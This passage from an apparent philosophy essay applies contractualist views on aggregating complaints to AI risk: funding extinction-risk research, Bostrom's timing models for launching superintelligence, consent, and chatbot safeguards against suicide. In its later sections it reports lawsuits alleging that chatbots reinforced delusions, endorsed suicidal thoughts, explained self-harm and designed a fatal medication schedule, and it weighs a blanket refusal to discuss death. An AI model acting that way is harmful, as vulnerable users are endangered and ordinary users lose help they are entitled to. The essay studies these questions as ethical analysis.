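4. The New Yorkers' complaints therefore count against the Texans', and together they are eight times as strong.

A defender of the ex ante view could deny the first step and save Ted. Francis thinks this is absurd, and offers a more extreme case in which a lottery will kill a trillion of the quintillion inhabitants of Andromeda, so each has a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If a risk that small is irrelevant to the certain loss of a hand, we should save Ted's hand and let the trillion die. Francis doubts that Frick can avoid this conclusion by adding a supplementary principle. The principle would have to favor saving 800 lives over saving one, without ever favoring the prevention of headaches over saving a life. It would then be a complete account of limited aggregation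 under risk, and ex ante complaints would be unnecessary.

A defender of the ex post view would accept the first step, because 800 people are sure to die, but reject the second. Otsuka, for example, holds that if somebody is almost certain to die, somebody has a strong complaint, even if we cannot say who. Francis asks who this could be. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. There is a 99 percent chance that someone will die, but each entrant's risk is only one in 100 million. We would not say that an entrant had a strong complaint if he or she had entered alone. Saying so because others have entered too makes one person's complaint depend on what happens to other people, which critics of aggregation were trying to avoid.

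### Three senses of strength

Francis now has to explain how a small risk of death can count against certain death without also ruling out new flight paths. He does this by distinguishing three things that people mean by the strength of a complaint:

| Sense of strength | What it determines | A Texan | A New Yorker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | How much the complaint adds to the total, if it counts | 1,000 | 0.1 |
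| Relevance-retaining | Whether it counts against stronger complaints | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Irrelevance-making | Whether it can stop weaker complaints from counting | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Other philosophers assume that these always go together. Francis discounts the aggregative and irrelevance-making strengths for probability but not the relevance-retaining strength, which depends on how badly the person might be harmed. With the fixed cut-off r from before, his rule becomes:

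complaint i counts toward option X if hᵢ ≥ r × Mₓ

score of X = the sum of pᵢ × hᵢ over every complaint that X satisfies and that counts

Here hᵢ is the harm person i might suffer, pᵢ is its probability, and Mₓ is the largest value of p × h among the complaints that X would leave unsatisfied.

In Curran's case, the public's complaints now count because each person might die. Their complaints total 100 million × 0.0005 = 50,000 and the patients' total 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, so Arthur should fund the research. The flight path case isn't a problem either. If the islander's risk is one in a million, his complaint has an irrelevance-making strength of only 0.001, so the travelers' convenience can count against it. Curran's objection works against a rule that discounts no kind of strength, whereas Francis discounts all but one.

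### Testing the reply

Francis can also explain why Harry must cross the road to save the choking child. Harry's complaint about a tiny risk of death is far weaker than the child's complaint, so the child comes first even if Harry's risk counts. The case would show that his risk is irrelevant only if no number of people facing the same risk could together outweigh the child.

Suppose we could save the child only by sending two million people across the road, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. On average, two of them would die. Sending them seems wrong, though it would not if each person would only get a headache. This suggests that small risks of death differ from headaches in a way the sacrifice test does not capture.

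But suppose the two million cross a bridge together, with a one-in-a-million chance that it collapses and kills them all. The expected number of deaths is the same, yet many people would be less sure that we should leave the child to choke. If their hesitation is justified, Francis's third step is mistaken and Curran is right that correlation matters. Francis can reply that each person runs the same risk on the bridge as on the road. This is true, and it is hard to say in which case a person has less to complain about. Still, the reply will not persuade anyone who thinks Arthur owes the ten patients a better reason than a remote possibility.

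The rule also has awkward results. If deaths are the only harms at stake, it requires minimizing expected deaths, however small the probabilities. With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 800 million would save 10.25 lives in expectation, so under the rule Arthur should let the ten patients die to achieve it. Anyone who objects to relying on such tiny probabilities in calculations of expected harm will have the same objection to this rule.

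When the victims are unknown, the rule even lets minor harms outweigh a death. Suppose we can prevent either the death of one Californian, to be chosen at random, or a migraine for everyone in Texas. Each Californian's risk of death is too small to stop the migraines from counting, so under the rule we should prevent the migraines if there are enough Texans. Joe Horton considers it bizarre to give a known person's life absolute priority over minor harms but not an unknown person's.

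Francis defends the difference with an example about in-flight entertainment. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, according to one estimate, and in-flight entertainment systems make up between 0.003 and 0.01 percent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems kills roughly 100 to 330 people a year. Few people conclude that airlines should remove the screens, but they might well do so if making the screens leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. The example shows, as Francis says, that people react differently to the two cases, but this may be because they haven't thought about the pollution.

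A more technical problem comes from basing relevance on the worst that might happen, because almost any minor harm has some remote chance of being fatal. An annoying phone call, for instance, might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of fatally distracting a driver. On a literal reading of the rule, the driver's whole complaint, including the annoyance, is then relevant to death. A little over a million annoying calls would then outweigh a life, which is what limited aggregation is supposed to prevent. Francis could repair this by treating the annoyance and the risk of death as separate complaints, so that only the risk of death counts.

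It can also be unclear whose prospects we should consider. Francis imagines a virus that will kill Superman and do lesser harm to everyone else in a city. We know that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. We could say that one person is certain to die, or that two people each have an even chance of dying. Francis proposes that a complaint should match the person's own assessment of the risk, but this resolves the ambiguity only when that person has the same information as we do. This is roughly true of AI catastrophes, where no one knows whether they will be a victim.

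Curran and Francis disagree mainly about whether one person's complaint can depend on what happens to others. Francis admits that his principle is the crux, and challenges those who reject it to explain in some other way why a million headaches do not outweigh a death. Curran's view is stronger in cases like the bridge, and Francis's in cases like the two million people crossing the road.

### A cut of one percentage point

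Curran's verdict also depends on how small Arthur's contribution is. The following illustration, which comes from none of these authors, keeps her sacrifice test and changes only the size of the decision. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of human extinction within the lifetimes of people alive today by one percentage point. Each person's complaint against going without the policy is then 20,000 times as strong as in Arthur's case:

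0.01 ÷ 0.0000005 = 20,000

To apply the test, we ask whether someone may refuse to run a 1 percent risk of death to save a stranger. At one death per ten million trips, a 1 percent risk equals the risk of 100,000 car trips, or more than four a day for 60 years. If Harry had a 1 in 100 chance of dying each time he crossed the road, crossing would be heroic, and most people would say he need not do it.

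| Cut in each person's risk of death | Compared with Arthur's case | Equivalent number of car trips | Expected lives saved among 8.2 billion | May someone refuse this risk to save a stranger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 10 million | 1 | 5 | 4,100 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 820,000 | Probably not |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 8.2 million | Unclear |
| 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 82 million | Probably |

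Curran states the test as a necessary condition, so passing it does not prove that a complaint is relevant. But she is following Voorhoeve's account, on which a complaint is relevant if its holder may put it ahead of a stranger's. The 8.2 billion complaints would then count and add up to 82 million deaths. Under limited aggregation, the policy would take priority over saving ten patients, or even ten million. Judging the complaints ex ante or ex post makes no difference, because with a risk of extinction both views give every person's complaint the same strength.

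Under strict non-aggregation, preventing one certain death takes priority over removing a 1 percent risk of death for everyone alive. Like the case of the woman in the bunker, this is a strong reason to reject the view.

The cut-off produces the same kind of jump here as it did for lost work. If a 1 percent risk just meets the cut-off, preventing it takes priority over preventing 81 million certain deaths, but if it falls just short, preventing one certain death comes first. Under the gradual version whose weights never reach zero, the policy would count as much as preventing 820,000 deaths. Arthur's research would count as much as preventing about one forty-thousandth of a death, so he should still treat the patients.

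No one knows whether any policy could achieve a cut this large. Toby Ord, whose estimates the Intergenerational Justice Review reprints, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over a century. If that is right, a policy that reduced this risk by a tenth would be enough. However, his figure includes some disasters short of extinction, and part of the risk would fall after most people now alive have died.

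### A donor and a government

Limited aggregation can therefore imply that a donor and a government should make opposite choices. Arthur should treat his patients, but a government that can cut the risk by a whole percentage point should do so, even if it means leaving many more patients to die.

This may be no more puzzling than the fact that people with different powers have different duties. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for giving weight to the distant future may be more robust for institutions than for individuals, partly because institutions can do much more. The US federal government, for example, spent about $6 trillion in 2022. Their argument depends on adding up benefits across people, but the point about scale also applies to individual complaints, which are stronger against those who can do more to reduce the risk.

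The difference is harder to defend if the government is only spending what many donors could have spent. Suppose 20,000 donors are each in Arthur's position, and each donation to research would cut everyone's risk of extinction by five in ten million. If each donor treats ten patients, they save 200,000 people. If they all fund research, they cut the risk by one percentage point and save 82 million people in expectation. Under limited aggregation, each donor should treat the patients, but a government that taxed the donors and spent the same money should fund the research, even though the number of people making the decision doesn't affect anyone's risk. Full aggregation avoids this conflict because it values each donation at one 20,000th of the whole.

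Heikkinen considers a related objection from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that a critic of aggregation cannot explain why we should vote or join a protest, since one more participant makes so little difference to anyone. He replies that small benefits can still be a reason to act when nothing much weightier competes with them. If voting meant leaving someone to die, we should save that person instead. This is a good answer about voting, but it doesn't solve the problem of the 20,000 donors, each of whom would be leaving ten people to die.

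In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran discusses a government with a similar choice. A volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. The government can pay either for engineering that would protect them or for treatment that would save one patient, Donald. The engineering would save 5,000 lives in expectation. But because the eruption would kill either everyone or no one, a contractualist who compares complaints one at a time must help Donald on either view. Curran admits this is hard to accept.

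Her solution is to judge whole programs instead of single projects. One project will probably save nobody, but a government that protected people from 10,000 separate dangers like the volcano would have a better than 99 percent chance of preventing at least one disaster. It could then justify the program ex post by pointing to people it expects to save.

She does not think the same defense works for extinction risks, and the cases do differ. Thousands of AI safety projects may all aim to prevent the same catastrophe, which can happen only once, so funding more of them does not make it almost certain that they will save someone. But together the projects can still greatly reduce that one risk, as the 20,000 donations do. If a government can justify a volcano project as part of a program, it is hard to see why a donor could not justify a gift to AI research in the same way, though only if enough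 other people give too.

Governments may also have a justification that Arthur lacks, because they often set policy before anyone knows who will need help. Otsuka suggested to Francis that someone who rejects aggregation could still accept a government policy of saving the greater expected number, if it is in everyone's interest beforehand. Moreno makes the same point about sending help to the place where more people are in danger. Each citizen is more likely to be in the larger group, so the policy improves everyone's chances. This gives each of them a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on adding up lives.

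Suppose Arthur's ten patients will come from the same country of 100 million, and no one yet knows who will fall ill. Each person has a one-in-ten-million chance of being a patient. Funding the treatment would cut each person's risk of death by about that much, and funding the research would cut it by five times as much. Everyone has reason to prefer the research, so on the ex ante view the government should fund it. Once the ten are diagnosed, their complaints become overwhelmingly strong, and on the same view the government should fund the treatment instead.

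The ex post view rules out this defense, because ten people will certainly die without the treatment, and almost certainly no one will die for lack of the research. The defense also fails for people who already know that they would lose from the policy. Someone with a chronic illness may know long before the government sets its budget that they will need the treatment. A health minister with ten named patients waiting for a decision is in the same position as Arthur.

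## What people alive today could object to in a gamble on superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Building it differs from the choices that Arthur and the health minister face, because the people it puts at risk could also benefit from it. It might cure most diseases and greatly lengthen their lives, or it might kill them all. A contractualist has to ask who could object to taking that chance, and how strongly.

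### Who can complain about extinction

Many philosophers think the worst thing about human extinction is that it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists cannot appeal to this loss, because people who are never born bear no burden and so have no complaint. They also cannot appeal to the end of civilization, because that loss is impersonal. They can still object to the pain, early death and psychological trauma that extinction would cause people who already exist.

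Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that contractualists need not accept this conclusion. Following Derek Parfit, they argue that existence can be good for someone without being better for that person than never existing. Failing to create someone who would have been glad to live therefore withholds a benefit, even though it imposes no burden. They see no reason why only burdens should be grounds for rejecting a principle.

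Almost everything we do affects which of the many possible people are born, so if each of them had a complaint as strong as a living person's, someone could reject almost any principle. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the complaints of possible people need not be equivalent to those of existing people. This may avoid moral paralysis, but we cannot compare complaints one at a time until we know how much weaker the complaints of possible people are.

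Curran sets the dispute aside by assuming that the number of future people is fixed and that they have the same kinds of complaint as we do. She argues that their complaints would still usually be weak, for the same reason as the public's complaints in Arthur's case. Even bringing progress forward by five years might improve each later life only slightly.

This argument is persuasive about most attempts to help the distant future, but less so about launching a superintelligence that has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction. The launch would reduce each future person's chance of ever living by a fifth. If future people can have complaints, their complaint against the launch could be strong. Otherwise, the case against it has to rest on what people now alive could lose.

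### The surgery analogy

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only people now alive, although Bostrom is best known for arguing that extinction matters because of the vast future it would destroy. He compares AI development to risky surgery for advanced heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. The patient may die during the operation, but will die before long without it and could gain many healthy years from it. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless something like superintelligence finds a way to reverse aging.

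His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone permanently has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

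(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent

The break-even risk depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, it falls to 33 percent.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls each year by a twentieth of what it was the year before. His formula gives a best delay of about nine years, when launching would carry a 32 percent chance of killing everyone. More elaborate versions give less weight to later years, or assume that safety research goes fastest once the system exists. Many favor developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

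Bostrom's 97 percent figure is a break-even point, not a level of risk he recommends. He says the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

One of those numbers matters a great deal, however. The basic timing model gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which produces a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people die late in life, so a short delay would cost far fewer lives than the model assumes. Suppose the risk from launching is 20 percent now and halves every ten years. The formula says to launch immediately, but with the actual death rate it says to wait almost 12 years. (The wait would be somewhat shorter if we allowed for the death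 rate to rise as people now alive grow older.)

The model averages years of life over everyone, so none of this is a contractualist argument. Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are worse off, but that changes the weights in the total and doesn't address what any one person could object to.

### A ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old

On the ex ante view, nobody has a complaint against a launch that improves everyone's prospects, however likely it is to kill them. Whether it does depends partly on age. The table below shows the highest risk of death at which launching immediately, instead of never, would raise each person's life expectancy. It assumes that a ten-year-old would otherwise live another 70 years, a forty-year-old another 40 and an eighty-year-old another nine.

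| Age | Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if success gives 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 95% | 22% |
| 40 | 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 80 | 9 | 99% | 69% |

If success brings 1,400 years of life, age makes little difference, and none of the three has a complaint at any risk below 95 percent. If it adds only 20 years, age matters much more. At a risk of 30 percent, launching would shorten the child's life expectancy by seven years and lengthen the eighty-year-old's by eleven. The eighty-year-old would lose more if we never launched than the child would if we did, so pairwise comparison favors launching, at least if we measure complaints in years.

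People of different ages disagree more when the choice is between launching now and waiting. Suppose again that the risk is 20 percent now and will be 5 percent in 20 years, and that success gives everyone still alive 1,400 more years. Assume the ten-year-old has a 99 percent chance of surviving the wait, the forty-year-old 95 percent and the eighty-year-old 3 percent.

| Age | Expected years if we launch now | Expected years if we wait | Complaint | Complaint if years after 70 have no value |
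|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,120 | 1,337 | 217 years, against launching now | About 10 years, against launching now |
| 40 | 1,120 | 1,283 | 163 years, against launching now | About 5 years, against launching now |
| 80 | 1,120 | 49 | 1,071 years, against waiting | None |

The eighty-year-old has by far the strongest complaint, because waiting almost certainly means missing the benefits. Under non-aggregation, we should therefore launch now, even if billions of younger people would be better off waiting. Limited aggregation could give the opposite answer. The child's complaint is about a fifth as strong as the eighty-year-old's, so it counts if the cut-off is 1/20, and five children outweigh one eighty-year-old. Because young people greatly outnumber the very old, we should probably wait on this view.

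Years of life are a crude measure of a complaint's strength, though. On Voorhoeve's account, strength also depends on how badly off the person would be without help. The child dies at ten if an early launch fails, while the eighty-year-old will probably live to about 89 if we wait. Someone who thinks the child's fate is much worse could give the child's complaint more weight than it has in the table.

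Bostrom discusses several ways of deciding who is worse off. Counting the years people have left favors the old, while counting the years they have already had favors the young. He rejects counting past years with an example in which two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30 unless treated, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger complaint merely from having lived for less time so far.

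Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view, that living much beyond about 70 adds little to a life. The last column of the table shows an extreme version of this view, in which the child has the strongest complaint. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness, loneliness and declining abilities, which a successful superintelligence might remove. He notes that even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

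This is a good argument against ignoring everything after 70, though it doesn't show that a person's thousandth year would be worth as much as their twentieth. The comparison doesn't require that much, because on the figures above, the eighty-year-old has the stronger complaint as long as life keeps its full value until about 110.

Better medicine could weaken that complaint even if no one launches superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does today.

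### A 97 percent chance of death, or death for 97 percent

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Suppose one option carries a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and otherwise lets everyone live for 1,400 years, while another certainly kills 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live that long. One could object that the simple model favors both, because each gives an average of 42 years, two more than doing nothing.

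Most people would find the plan monstrous. In one respect the gamble is even worse, because it will probably end humanity, whereas the plan would leave about 246 million survivors. The objector concludes that we cannot use a model that favors the gamble to decide what we should do.

Critics of aggregation can distinguish the two cases, but the result depends on whether anyone knows who will die. For simplicity, suppose everyone is the same age and would otherwise live 40 more years.

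| Case | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| 97% chance that everyone dies | No one has a complaint | No one has a complaint, if each person's possible gain can offset their own possible loss |
| 97% certainly die, chosen by lottery | No one has a complaint before the draw | About 8 billion people have a complaint about certain death |
| 97% certainly die, and we know who | The same 8 billion people have a complaint | The same 8 billion people have a complaint |

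The complaints in the last two rows are not automatically decisive. Each victim loses 40 years and each survivor gains 1,360, so if we measured complaints only in years, the survivors' would be stronger, and even pairwise comparison would favor the killing. To reject the plan, a contractualist has to hold that losing the rest of an ordinary life is worse than missing centuries added to one, or that people have a special complaint against being killed for someone else's benefit. Both claims seem reasonable, but a critic of aggregation who relies on either here cannot go back to counting years when the young and the old disagree about timing.

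The lottery raises the same problem for the ex ante view as the case of the hostages in opaque boxes. Before the draw, everyone has a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years of life, which is slightly better in expectation than 40 years for certain, so the view permits a plan that will certainly kill 8 billion people.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, explain what is wrong with this reasoning. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, are going blind, and a stranger, Teresa, can give them both one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with considerably impaired sight, valued at 0.8. The second gives one child perfect sight, valued at 1, and leaves the other with severely impaired sight, valued at 0.65, and each child has an equal chance of the better result. The ex ante view favors the second medicine because it gives each child an expected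 value of 0.825, compared with 0.8 for the first.

But Teresa cares about whoever ends up worst off. If she knew whether Bill or Adam would be the unlucky one, she would choose the equal medicine for his sake in either case. So she already knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that it would be irrational to choose anything else. Similarly, we would refuse to kill the loser of the lottery if we knew who it would be, no matter who it was, so we should refuse before the draw.

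Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say explicitly that their argument implies nothing about cases where everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, so it doesn't apply to the gamble in which everyone shares the same fate. With full information, we would launch the superintelligence if it would succeed and not if it would fail. Since we don't know which will happen, we can't infer what we would choose with full information.

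The separateness of persons also distinguishes the gamble from the lottery. In *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons* (2012), Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that this separateness requires us to weigh gains and losses within one life differently from gains and losses between people. For each person, the shared gamble resembles surgery, but in the lottery most people die so that others can live longer. *Risk and Unfairness* defends a distinct complaint of this kind, that some people are better off at others' expense.

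So the objection works against averaging, and against the ex ante view when a lottery chooses the victims. It does not show that the shared gamble wrongs people in the same way, but a contractualist can still agree that the gamble is the worse prospect because it will probably end humanity.

### Consent, children and the survival of humanity

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning that a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent. Haggstrom thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

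People have reason to want a say in decisions that could kill them, even when the odds are in their favor. So although the contractualist test does not itself require actual consent, they could object to a principle that lets a company take the risk without asking them. A majority vote would not fully answer this objection, because the people who voted against the launch would face the same risk.

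Bostrom's disclaimer about policy is a partial defense, because an estimate of the risks and benefits can inform a decision without settling who should make it. But he also sums up the practical lesson of his models as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which is advice about what to do. Anyone who follows that advice still needs to say who may decide to take the gamble.

Haggstrom also doubts that the models reflect what people want. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom accepts that people are cautious about such bets, noting that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. He therefore tests a version in which each extra year adds less value than the one before. Applying his medium setting to the simplest model lowers the break-even risk only from 97 to 93 percent.

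If someone cares only about their own lifespan and believes the promise of 1,400 years, refusing a 1 percent risk makes sense only if they value 1,400 years barely 1 percent more than 40. Few people value long life that little. Someone who refuses probably doesn't believe the promise or cares about something besides their own years.

People alive today also care about their children. Bostrom agrees that a grandparent might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but says younger people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. They might when added up across people, but they need not within any one person's complaint. If an eighty-year-old cares more about a grandchild's safety than about living for centuries, she may have no complaint against waiting.

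People alive today could also object because they care whether humanity survives. Haggstrom, for example, is concerned for future generations and objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves this concern out. Bostrom acknowledges that people have such preferences, but leaves the question of how the timing of superintelligence affects humanity's long-term survival to future work.

A contractualist can take humanity's survival into account if living people have personal reasons to care about it. Someone who has spent decades raising a family, restoring a forest or working on a cure may reasonably want other people to outlive them. If that person dies an ordinary death or in a failed operation, their family and everyone else live on, but a failed launch of superintelligence would leave no one.

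## Severe AI harms to a few people against small benefits to many

Unlike a superintelligence that killed everyone, most AI products in use today help a great many people a little and occasionally do terrible harm to one person. How severe a harm is for the person who suffers it, how likely it is to happen to that person, and whether we know the person's name are separate questions. Assuming that critics of aggregation always put such victims first, because they prefer identifiable people to statistics, confuses the three.

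### Severe, likely and known by name

Suppose a company makes insulin pumps that run on AI software, and one particular fault always kills the user. The harm is equally severe in all four cases below, so only the other two properties vary. As before, a certain death has a strength of 1,000.

| Case | Risk to any one person, on the company's evidence | Name known? | Strongest ex ante complaint | Strongest ex post complaint |
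|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's pump is about to fail | Certain | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pump 4471 is about to fail, and its owner never registered it | Certain | No | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One of a million pumps has the fault, and no one can tell which | 1 in a million | No | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Only Ruth uses a new pump, which has a one-in-a-million chance of failing | 1 in a million | Yes | 0.001 | 0.001 |

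The name makes no difference on either view. The company has as strong a reason to save the owner of pump 4471 as to save Ruth, and knowing Ruth's name does not make a one-in-a-million risk any worse for her.

The two views disagree only about the case of one faulty pump among a million, because on the ex ante view a complaint is strong only if the harm is likely for a particular person. Steuwer's version discounts complaints for genuine chance but not for ignorance. The fault is already in someone's pump, so on this version the complaint also has a strength of 1,000. If a truly random process were going to pick the pump tonight, the strength would be 0.001.

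Whether to add complaints is a separate question. Full aggregation gives the same four numbers as the ex post view, since a million complaints of 0.001 add up to 1,000. The two lead to different decisions only when many other people would lose something small if the company acted. In those cases, refusing to add complaints protects whoever faces the severe harm, whether or not we can name them. Only the ex ante view also favors people who are individually likely to be victims, and these are usually the people we can identify. With some AI harms, such as sexual deepfakes, the harm is severe and the victim is both likely to be harmed and identifiable, because the maker chooses a particular target. These three properties do not all occur together when chatbots contribute to suicide.

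### Chatbots and suicide

OpenAI's latest rates come from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had some 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the two groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

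By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the rates have not changed, the groups now number about 1.5 million and 700,000. But OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the results a great deal. The groups also overlap, so we cannot add them together.

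The figures count people who show signs of distress, many of whom would be in distress even without ChatGPT. The figures don't measure how many people the chatbot has harmed or helped.

Some families blame chatbots for deaths. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The next month, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

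Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on October 14. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that there were also dozens of private suits by October. OpenAI replied to the eight states that no system can be perfect, and that its protections for young people go further than those of many other AI products. In November, Oregon filed a $2 billion suit alleging that poor age checks and parental controls contributed to a school shooting in British Columbia, according to EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026).

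The lawsuits identify victims only after they have been harmed. When a company decides whether to add a safeguard, it usually doesn't know who will die without it. Those people are like the unknown person with the one faulty pump among a million. A family's grief may rightly move a regulator to act, but the regulator would be protecting future users whom no one can yet identify.

Some rules about AI incidents don't cover deaths of this kind because they count victims in a single event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, sets one of its thresholds at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A chatbot that contributed to a hundred suicides, one at a time, would not meet that threshold. This kind of threshold is hard to defend on any of the views discussed here. Under full aggregation,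 a hundred separate deaths are as bad as a hundred at once, and under pairwise comparison, each person's complaint is equally strong whether the deaths happen separately or together.

### A safeguard that annoys a billion people

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and will cause 100 suicides among them over the next year. The company could prevent them all by making the chatbot refuse to discuss death or despair with anyone. This would briefly annoy each user, a loss with a strength of 0.001. The numbers are illustrative.

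Under full aggregation, the company should leave the chatbot as it is, because a billion annoyances add up to a strength of a million and 100 deaths add up to only 100,000. A critic of aggregation who judges ex post should favor adding the safeguard, because somebody is almost certain to die without it and no one's annoyance is relevant to a death. On the ex ante view, the answer depends on how well the company can recognize vulnerable users. The last two columns apply limited aggregation with two different cut-offs.

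| What the company knows | Risk of death to each person in the group | Strength of each complaint | Ex ante, r = 1/20 | Ex ante, r = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who is vulnerable | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | No safeguard | No safeguard |
| All the victims will be among 1.5 million users who show signs of suicidal intent | 1 in 15,000 | 0.07 | Safeguard | No safeguard |
| All the victims will be among 1,000 users in acute crisis | 1 in 10 | 100 | Safeguard | Safeguard |

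If the company can't tell who is in danger, every user has the same prospects, and each would lose ten times as much from the annoyance as from the risk. If it can narrow the danger to 1.5 million people, each of their complaints is about 67 times as strong as a complaint about annoyance. With a cut-off of 1/100, the annoyances still count and together outweigh the complaints of the people in danger, but with a cut-off of 1/20 they don't count. Strict non-aggregation gives the same results as the 1/20 column in all three cases.

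The same hundred people would die in each case, so the ex ante view gives them more protection only because the company has learned more. This seems to reward ignorance, since a company that avoided finding out which users were in danger would face weaker complaints than one that looked. A defender of the ex ante view can reply that users could reasonably reject a principle that lets a company avoid finding out when it easily could. That is a good reply, but it doesn't apply when the company has looked carefully and still cannot tell who is in danger.

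If a company can recognize vulnerable users, it can also restrict the safeguard to them, so that most other people have nothing to object to. The burden then falls mainly on people whom the system flags by mistake. OpenAI compares detecting vulnerable users to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a system detected 90 percent of the 1.5 million users who show signs of suicidal intent and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 11.3 million people, only 12 percent of them correctly.

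How much this matters depends on what happens to the people the system flags. An unnecessary suggestion to call a helpline does them little harm. But an alert sent to a violent parent could seriously harm a teenager, whose complaint might then be relevant even when weighed against someone else's risk of death.

Some safeguards place almost no burden on other users. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones. In the company's tests across several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. If these results hold up, hardly anyone has a complaint against the notes, except perhaps about privacy, and even a defender of full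 aggregation should want them.

The strength of a vulnerable user's complaint about a missing safeguard also depends on how well the safeguard would work. Transluce, a research organization, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes did poorly in less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide.

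OpenAI's alerts to parents appear less reliable. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents, who received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the institute's findings and defends how it links accounts.

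Even a perfect test for suicidal intent, given when people first log on, would miss those who become suicidal later. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents families, has sued over the suicide of a 15-year-old boy who, it says, had no history of mental health problems. It alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him over three months that life was suffering. If that is right, the warning signs were in his conversations with ChatGPT, and no test could have identified him at the start.

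Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. Nothing in that allegation suggests she was suicidal. To protect users like these, a company needs safeguards that cover everyone, and the ex ante case for such safeguards is weakest when they inconvenience other people.

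### When the people at risk also benefit

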